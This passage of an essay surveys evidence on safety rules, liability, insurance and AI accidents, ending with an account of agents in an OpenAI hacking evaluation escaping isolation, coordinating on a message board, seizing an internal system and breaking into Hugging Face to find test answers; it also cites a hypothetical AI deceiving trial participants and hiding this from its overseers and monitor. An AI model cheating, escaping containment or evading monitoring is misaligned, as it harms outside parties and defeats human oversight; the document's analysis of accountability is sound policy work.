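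California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales or the firm's chance of survival.

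*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was not quite a randomised trial, though people often call it one. According to a review of the paper for the US Department of Labor, which has the same title, the researchers did not have the list from which California drew its sample, so they had to build their own comparison group, matched on industry, region and other features. The review rated the causal evidence as moderate.

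The same three researchers then studied a real lottery, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used for years to decide which of the most dangerous American workplaces to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the chosen workplaces. For those it did inspect, the reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace.

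Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a higher estimate from the lottery, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. The longer period probably accounts for some of the difference. Inspectors also later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which may account for more of it, because these visits make inspections look less effective than they are unless the analysis adjusts for them. But the lower estimate deserves considerable weight because the researchers committed to its method before they saw the results.

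Inspections look cheap even on the lower estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented, though employers also had to pay for any repairs. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Simply inspecting the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

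Publicity may work better than the inspection itself. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened at other companies in the same industry near each group.

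*One Press Release on OSHA Violations Yields Compliance Equal to 210 Inspections*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, reports that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. The effect faded with distance but extended up to 31 miles. There were also fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed an estimated 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

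The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the neighbours improved only in areas with strong unions, most likely because bad publicity gave workers more power to demand safer conditions. An AI regulator could publish violations too, but few AI developers have unions, and it isn't obvious that customers or engineers would apply the same pressure. Still, the study shows that threats can prevent accidents, since employers who had not been fined changed how they ran their workplaces because they feared a press release about them.

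### The surgical checklist

Required procedures depend on people carrying them out properly, as the surgical checklist shows. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and checks that the pulse oximeter is working. Before the patient leaves, someone confirms that the sponge and instrument counts are right.

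Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They followed 3,733 operations before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. However, the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff who know researchers are watching may take more care in general.

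Ontario told its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, and from July 2010 they had to report publicly how often they used it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted the checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

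This rules out anything like the pilot's result. The checklist may still have helped, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the small fall in deaths was real, about 60 fewer people died in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

Lucian Leape, a Harvard surgeon who had helped found the study of medical error, wrote in the same journal that the Ontario checklist had probably failed because staff weren't really using it. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but staff can tick a box without stopping to talk. The pilot hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist and adapt it. Requiring Ontario's hospitals to complete the form couldn't ensure that their surgeons believed in it.

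The checklist has had better results where hospitals received more support. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that included training and coaching. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4 to 2.8 percent between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed than those that don't, so we can't tell from the South Carolina figures what ordering hospitals to use the checklist would have achieved.

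It is therefore unclear how much making the checklist compulsory reduced its benefit in Ontario. Part of the gap may exist because an order can't produce commitment. The pilot may also have overstated the benefit, or Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the list. A rule requiring engineers to review every alert from an AI agent would carry the same risk as the checklist, because a log can show that someone opened each alert but not that they thought about it.

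### Safety cases and management systems

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator be required to submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain introduced the requirement in 1992.

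No British platform has had a comparable disaster since then. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because a clean record would not be very surprising even if they did nothing. If such a disaster would have happened about once every 25 years without the law, and the law halved the risk, the chance of 30 years without a disaster would be 55 percent with the law and 30 percent without it.

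Researchers can count smaller events instead, such as gas leaks, which are common enough to show a trend. Reported leaks on British platforms have fallen considerably since the 1990s. But the North Sea has also been producing less oil and gas, the industry ran its own campaigns against leaks, and the government moved offshore safety to a new regulator at about the time it introduced safety cases. A company can also reduce small leaks without getting better at preventing the rare sequence of failures that destroys a platform.

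A bad safety case can add to the danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors. The contractors had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards they listed unresolved. He concluded that the people who wrote and checked the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork.

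There is better evidence on management rules for everyday accidents. Since 1991 California has required every employer to have a programme for finding and correcting hazards, training workers and investigating injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND evaluated the rule in 2012. Inspectors mostly checked whether the employer had a written programme, and penalising employers for lacking one had no visible effect on injuries. In about 5 percent of inspections they looked further and penalised the employer for failing to do what the programme requires, such as training workers. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Some of that fall may be natural recovery from a bad year, but the difference between the two groups suggests that a management rule can reduce injuries if inspectors check whether employers carry out their programmes.

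Lori Bennear (2007) found a similar-sized effect in pollution control. Some American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. Their reported releases fell by about 30 percent more than those of factories in other states, but the effect seemed to fade after about six years.

Nobody has comparable evidence for disasters. In 2018 the US National Academies published *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, which covered pipelines and offshore oil, among other industries. The committee had to compare "prescriptive" rules with "performance-based" ones, but objected that people use both labels so loosely that they obscure the choice. It preferred to classify rules by whether they require an action or a result, and whether they address one component or the danger as a whole. It also said that the effectiveness of rules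 against catastrophes is inherently hard to assess because catastrophes are rare. Regulators in these industries have to choose largely by reasoning about which kind of rule suits the hazard and what their own staff can check.

### Which rules worked

| Kind of rule | Example | Measured effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required equipment | Stability control | Fatal single-vehicle crashes down 38% in cars and 56% in light trucks | High for the device, moderate for the law's share |
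| Required equipment | Automatic couplers | Coupling injuries per trainman down 60% from 1899 to 1901 | Fairly high |
| Required use of equipment | Strict seat belt laws | Deaths of vehicle occupants down 5 to 9% | Fairly high |
| Required packaging | Child-resistant caps | Child deaths from prescription medicines down about 45% | Moderate |
| Inspection with penalties | OSHA's lottery | Serious injuries down 3 to 9% | Fairly high that the effect is small |
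| Publicity for violations | OSHA's press releases | Violations at nearby workplaces down 73% | Moderate, and only where unions are strong |
| Required procedure | Surgical checklist in Ontario | No detectable change in deaths | High that there was no large effect |
| Required management system | California's injury prevention programmes | Injuries down over 20% where inspectors checked practice, no visible effect where they checked paperwork | Fairly low |
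| Safety case | Offshore oil | No reliable estimate for disasters | Very low |

Rules have worked best when they required a physical device that engineers already understood, to prevent a common accident. Rules that required procedures or paperwork have done less unless somebody checked what happened in practice. This fits the hierarchy of controls, which ranks physical safeguards above procedures. The largest reductions in deaths and injuries in the table came from equipment that the law required companies to install, which suggests that law and engineering work together.

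This comparison somewhat favors equipment rules, though, because legislators tend to require a device after it has worked in practice, as Congress did with couplers. They turn to management systems and safety cases when the danger is complicated and they have no simple device to require. Equipment rules would have a worse record if legislators had to guess which equipment works, and safety cases might have a better one if regulators used them on easy problems.

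Researchers also study accidents that happen often enough to count. Every type of accident in the table except the last happens thousands of times a year in a large country, or did at the time. Government agencies prefer to evaluate rules they expect to have worked, and a rule that prevented nothing may never be studied. The average safety rule is therefore probably less effective than the ones in the table.

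For AI, the evidence best supports requiring controls that engineers already know how to build and test, such as network isolation, against failures that occur often enough to measure. It supports any particular rule against a catastrophe that has never happened much less. Railways were already using the coupler that Congress required in 1893, so a legislature that ordered an untested safeguard for advanced AI could not expect the same results.

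## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

In most of the accidents behind this evidence, the company responsible or its insurer could afford to pay. But an AI system that disabled a power grid might do more damage than its developer is worth, and a court cannot collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The threat of damages only partly deters such a defendant.

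*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how being unable to pay for the full harm affects how much care people take. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In the dosing example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, no testing, moderate testing and high testing cost 0, 3 and 6. The chances of an accident are 15, 10 and 8 percent, and the harm is 100. Suppose the company has only 50. Under strict liability, its expected total cost is 7.5 with no testing, 8 with moderate testing (3 for the testing plus an expected loss of 5) and 10 with high testing. So it does no testing, although moderate testing is best for society.

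| Company's assets | Cost with no care | Cost with moderate care | Cost with high care | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 7.2 | None | None |
| 50 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 | None | Moderate |
| 80 | 12 | 11 | 12.4 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 100 | 15 | 13 | 14 | Moderate | Moderate |

The three cost columns are for strict liability, where moderate testing lowers the chance of losing everything by 5 percentage points. That is worth 3 only to a company with more than 60 to lose. Under negligence, a company that tests moderately owes nothing at all, so it compares 3 with 15 percent of its assets and tests if it has more than 20. (These figures assume, as Shavell does, that spending on care doesn't reduce the assets a court could take.)

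Negligence therefore works better for companies with assets between 20 and 60, provided the court knows what care was due. Strict liability also loses its other advantage. It stopped a company that could pay in full from selling to the small hospital, where the company would have earned only 8. A company with assets of 50 expects to lose only 7.5 in damages, so it makes the sale without testing and causes an expected harm of 15.

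Even a very rich company can have this problem. Suppose a flaw in a frontier model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and fixing it would cost $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the fix is worth making. But a developer worth $100 billion expects to lose only $10 million by leaving the flaw alone, so under either liability rule it would save money by not fixing it. The developer would have to be worth more than $500 billion for the fix to save it money.

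Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company, but that many start-ups could not. In mid-2025 Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these companies could insure against a $1 trillion bill, which is close to the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, estimated by Trout at about $1.1 trillion.

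Trout also doubts that a shortage of assets is the main thing distorting developers' decisions. The simple model leaves out the race for market share and the future profits that a company would also lose in bankruptcy. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

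In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes making the company pay for this risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same failing.

Suppose the flaw also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident the company can pay for, such as an AI agent emptying a few hundred bank accounts. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever that happens, the flaw costs the company an extra $100 million on average. That equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the $50 million fix is now a bargain. In general, the award should be

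*L* × (*p*<sub>c</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>s</sub>)

where *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, *p*<sub>c</sub> its probability and *p*<sub>s</sub> the probability of the smaller accident. Here a jury would need to estimate that the flaw causes about a hundred smaller accidents for every catastrophe.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. By the formula above, though, $2 billion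 is enough only if the deployment was certain to end in such a lawsuit. If the chance of a lawsuit was one in ten, the total award should be $20 billion.

American law makes awards like this difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a developer that misjudged its model may be guilty of neither. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil acknowledges both obstacles, but argues that punitive damages exist partly to make up for compensation that deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could reform the law on punitive damages. A statute could drop the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder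 to get around.

A jury would probably also struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would be better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply, but a jury needs a more precise estimate than a regulator does. A regulator deciding on a permit only has to judge whether the risk is too high, whereas a jury that overestimates the risk tenfold makes the award ten times too large.

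The scheme also depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion bears the full expected cost of the $1 trillion risk only if accidents it can pay for are at least 50 times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability would deter too little if developers expected few of these smaller accidents. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent the small accidents did nothing to prevent the large one. For example, a developer might train its model never to touch bank accounts, which would cut the expected punitive damages without reducing the chance of catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

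Concealment seems to me at least as serious a problem. If $10 billion depends on whether a failure looks like deception by the model or an ordinary bug, the company has a strong reason not to investigate. Aviation regulators waive some penalties so that people will report early warnings, whereas Weil's proposal would attach the largest penalties to those warnings, at least when someone was injured.

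Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law cannot make a company take proper care against harms larger than its capitalization, and that regulation should fill the gap. Weil replied that rules are good at making companies adopt known safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones, while strict liability rewards that search. Van der Merwe and colleagues are right about current law. Weil shows that a legislature could extend tort law further than they acknowledged, but only to catastrophes that give some warning.

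### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. This partly addresses the worry that the most optimistic developer will release first, since that developer would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. A developer could avoid this only by setting aside enough capital of its own.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the dosing company with assets of 50 does no testing, full cover at a fair price costs 15, while going without costs it an expected 7.5. Half the premium would pay for harm that patients would otherwise bear. A law requiring insurance changes this, but only if the company would be liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) point out that insurance alone probably won't make companies pay for the harm they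 cause others.

The company's choice now depends on whether the insurer can see how careful it is. If the insurer can, it charges less for more testing, with premiums of 15, 10 or 8. The company's total cost, including testing, is then 15, 13 or 14, so it chooses moderate testing and turns down the small hospital, as it would if it could pay for all the harm itself.

If the insurer can't see whether the company tests, the premium is the same either way, and the company stops testing. The insurance requirement may then make accidents more likely. A company with assets of 80 would have tested without insurance to protect those assets, but once it has full cover, its accident rate rises from 10 to 15 percent.

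Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared compulsory insurance with a rule that lets only companies with enough assets engage in a risky activity. An asset rule doesn't weaken companies' reasons to take care, so it can be the better choice when insurers can't observe precautions. However, it excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. In AI, such a rule would favor the largest developers.

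### The nuclear precedent

The usual model for compulsory AI insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear power plants. Congress passed it after private insurers refused to cover the plants at a price the utilities could afford, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

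Under the act, each plant buys private insurance, about $500 million of it as of 2024. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. The industry isn't liable for costs beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about them.

Pooling gives operators a reason to worry about each other's plants. It also spreads the cost so widely that an operator with one reactor pays only about 1 percent of the second layer for an accident it caused. But operators have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of destroying a very expensive reactor.

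Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Government inspectors visit the same plants, so it is hard to say how much the insurers have improved safety.

Weil thinks the act is a poor model for AI. A cap on liability may be tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. CSIS also objects that there are about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while one defect in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once.

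The second objection applies more to the businesses that use AI than to the companies that build it, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to raise $16 billion together, each would owe $3.2 billion. The largest could pay that, and each would have a much stronger interest in its rivals' safety than a reactor operator has in the safety of other reactors.

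### What insurers did about hacking

People once hoped that insurers would make computers more secure. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Insurers were supposed to learn from their claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for them, as a fire insurer charges less for a building with sprinklers.

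The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer the discounts. They sent companies long questionnaires, from which they could learn whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most ended up pricing by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that cannot observe how much care the insured takes.

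Insurers also didn't learn much from claims. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

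Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped companies limit their liability without doing much to reduce the danger, and expect the same with many AI systems. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to count.

Others read this history differently. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic safeguard, even if the insurer can't price the remaining risk, and that basing premiums on a company's size at least makes it pay more as it does more of a risky activity. Schwarcz and Wolff tell the history of a market without comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they can't rule out a modest benefit from insurance.

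Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence, and it favors insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), whom Trout cites, studied what happened when an American state stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks and owners closed or replaced them. An insurer can easily find out how old a tank is, but would have much more trouble finding out whether a frontier model will deceive its overseers.

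### How insurers treat AI now

For now, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 of them filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, up to $25 million or $50 million per customer.

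AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Insurers mainly fear that one model's mistake will produce thousands of claims at once, because they usually rely on spreading risk across customers whose losses are unrelated.

An exclusion doesn't necessarily make anyone less careful. A hospital that loses its AI cover has to pay for accidents itself, so it may test the dosing system more thoroughly or stop using it. But an insurer that has stopped covering AI won't inspect these systems or teach hospitals how to prevent accidents.

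Trout, who works for an AI insurer, wants a law to bring insurers back for the worst risks only. It would require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies could not contain the usual exclusions, such as those for failures of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not use its own insurance company to meet the requirement. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to be unable to provide much more than $500 million of cover. The developers would therefore have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government would make existing insurers form a pool.

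Such an insurer would have advantages over the ones that sold cyber cover. With only a handful of customers, it could send engineers to each of them, and it would have no competitors offering an easier inspection. But the insurer's liability also has a limit. If it covers $2 billion and the flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the insurer expects to lose only $200,000, while the expected harm is $100 million. It therefore has even less reason to insist on the $50 million fix than the developer had, since the developer expected to lose $10 million. Trout answers that measures against smaller catastrophes should also make the largest ones less likely. That may be true of network isolation, but it is the same assumption that Weil has to make about punitive damages.

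### Harm beyond any payment

If an AI system killed everyone, or left survivors without a functioning legal system, no victim could sue and no insurer would settle a claim. So the prospect of paying damages gives developers no further reason to avoid such an outcome.

Payments can still influence a company's decisions if it has to make them before a disaster. Punitive damages for an earlier accident would work this way, as would insurance premiums. Trout suggests the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that no private insurer will cover. These premiums would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. Weil doubts that such a tax is practical, because officials can't measure how much one decision in a laboratory adds to the danger the way they can measure carbon dioxide emissions.

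The amounts also become absurdly large. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100,000 trillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would be valued at about $100 billion. Holding companies to that figure would in effect forbid the activity to almost everyone, which a government could do more simply by refusing permits.

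Other harms are irreversible even if the courts survive. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, a court can make the developer compensate the victims but cannot recall the copies. Weil accepts that published models may need direct regulation, partly because some of their effects are too indirect to sue over. For example, a foreign laboratory might learn from a published model and catch up, and an American rival might then rush out an unsafe system.

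The court may also have no power over the company that caused the harm. An American victim who wins a judgment against a Chinese developer may never collect it. Weil suggests a treaty under which the two countries would enforce each other's judgments, but admits it may not be feasible.

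## What AI accidents have shown so far

No AI developer has yet caused more harm than it could pay for. Driverless cars have had enough accidents for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Break-ins by AI models are rarer and too varied for researchers to calculate a rate. The best documented is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, where the useful evidence is what people at OpenAI knew and when they decided to continue.

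### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. By its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

The comparison is complicated because people don't report every crash, while Waymo has to report most of its own. American officials estimate that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, and Waymo's researchers have raised the crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 73 percent.

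Insurance claims are a useful check because injured people, rather than the company, file them. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Waymo was involved in that study too, but a company would find it hard to overlook claims made against it.

The data are much less informative about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so about three would be expected over Waymo's distance. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one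 of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The crash counts in the statistics even though nobody blames the Waymo.

Engineers deserve most of the credit for Waymo's low crash rate, since federal regulators never told the company how its software should drive. The law helped most clearly by requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has ordered these reports since 2021 and publishes them. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five. Waymo might have published its figures anyway, but a company with a bad record probably would not have.

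The effect of permits on the safety of Waymo's cars is less clear. California requires permits from two agencies, while Arizona requires little more than a company's statement that its cars can obey the law. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both states, which suggests that California's permits aren't the main reason. But Waymo uses largely the same software everywhere, so anything it fixed to satisfy California would also have protected people in Arizona.

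### Permits, recalls and lawsuits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis on the same San Francisco streets under the same rules. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to clear the road. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials only the part of the video before the dragging.

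The money Cruise had to pay was small compared with the loss of its permits, which stopped the business. It paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for crash reports that didn't mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Its settlement with the pedestrian was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

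The power to suspend a permit therefore gave the state a much bigger threat than damages would have. But a company that could lose everything after one bad crash has a strong reason to hide the details, as critics of blame would expect. California responded by treating the concealment as a separate ground for suspension, which at least gives other companies a reason to disclose the whole video.

Lawsuits over AI accidents can take years. In April 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. More than six years later, in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The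 driver had admitted fault, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

Reaching for a phone while driving is a typical lapse, and no verdict will stop people from doing it. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads is a durable precaution, which Tesla could have chosen once for every car. The jury therefore held Tesla responsible for the decision that the law has the best chance of changing, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Regulators acted sooner. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled two million cars to strengthen the warnings that tell drivers to pay attention. The agency opened a new inquiry a few months later because drivers were still crashing.

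After the Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The most recent enforcement came before anyone was hurt. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which California had no power to order, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops.

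These near misses were hard to hide because police officers were standing in the road. Recalls also work unusually well on driverless cars, because a recall is often a software update that the company can send to every car in the fleet, whereas other drivers don't learn anything when one human driver learns not to enter a construction zone.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the incident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using 898 difficult tasks. It had left off many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them. It had tried to cut the models off from the internet, but they got past their isolation. Between July 10 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for answers to the test.

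The agents were cheating. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 198 (93 percent) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, and that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The incident looked like a crime to Hugging Face, but it counts as an accident because nobody at OpenAI intended it.

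OpenAI had several chances to stop the incident. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the timeline from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
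| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | Let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | Another alert showed that agents had taken over an internal system | Fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 10 to 13 | Nothing, while about 700 agents took part in the intrusion | Did not respond |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led staff to discover that OpenAI's own models were responsible | Shut down the research models on July 23 and stopped training on July 25 |
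| July 29 | A last copy of a model was still running | Ended the 64-day sequence |

OpenAI's version differs slightly at the end, where it says staff began stopping the evaluation on July 19. Both accounts include the June decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff determined the evaluation did not need to stop.

Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the decisions made in May and June. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the outside analysis also didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

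### Where the decisions fall on the ladder of fault

No one at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so the highest level of blame applies to nobody there. The company might claim the lowest level, arguing that no one could have foreseen the particular way the models got out. That could be true of May 26, but it is much harder to believe of July 7, when the company had known for six weeks that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

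The main fault in May seems to have been a failure to pass on information. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An employee who doesn't mention an odd finding has made a mistake, but a company that hasn't decided who should be told about such findings has neglected a simple precaution, which looks like ordinary negligence. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may approve a restart.

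On June 27, staff looked at the alert, understood roughly what had caused it, and chose to carry on. Whether they were reckless depends on how much danger to outsiders they saw. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there had been two hundred, carrying on after this one would look normal, and Sidney Dekker would warn against judging the decision by what happened in July. A finding of negligence seems more likely than one of recklessness.

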